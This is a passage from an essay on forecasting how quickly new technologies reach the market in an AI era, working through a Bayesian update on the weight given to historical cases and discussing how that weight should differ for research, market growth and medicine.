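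The weight given to past cases should also change as evidence comes in. Two of the 13 technologies, or about 15%, reached the market within five years of invention: LCD televisions and compact fluorescent lamps. A forecaster might start with 80% weight on past cases and 20% on the view that AI has changed the pattern, and think that the chance of reaching the market within five years would be 60% if it had. If a new technology then reaches the market in that time, the result is about four times as likely under the view that AI has changed the pattern, and the weight on past cases falls to about 51%. The forecaster would have to judge several such technologies, chosen before their outcomes were known, to avoid counting only the fast ones.

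It makes sense to weigh the historical record differently at each stage. For research in mathematics and software, the results of 2026 are strong enough to outweigh much of that record. For market growth, past cases still deserve most of the weight, except for software that people can use on devices they already own. Medicine could provide better evidence of a shorter path than another famous mathematical proof would, if drugs that AI helped design went from first human trial to approval much faster than earlier drugs, outside an emergency.
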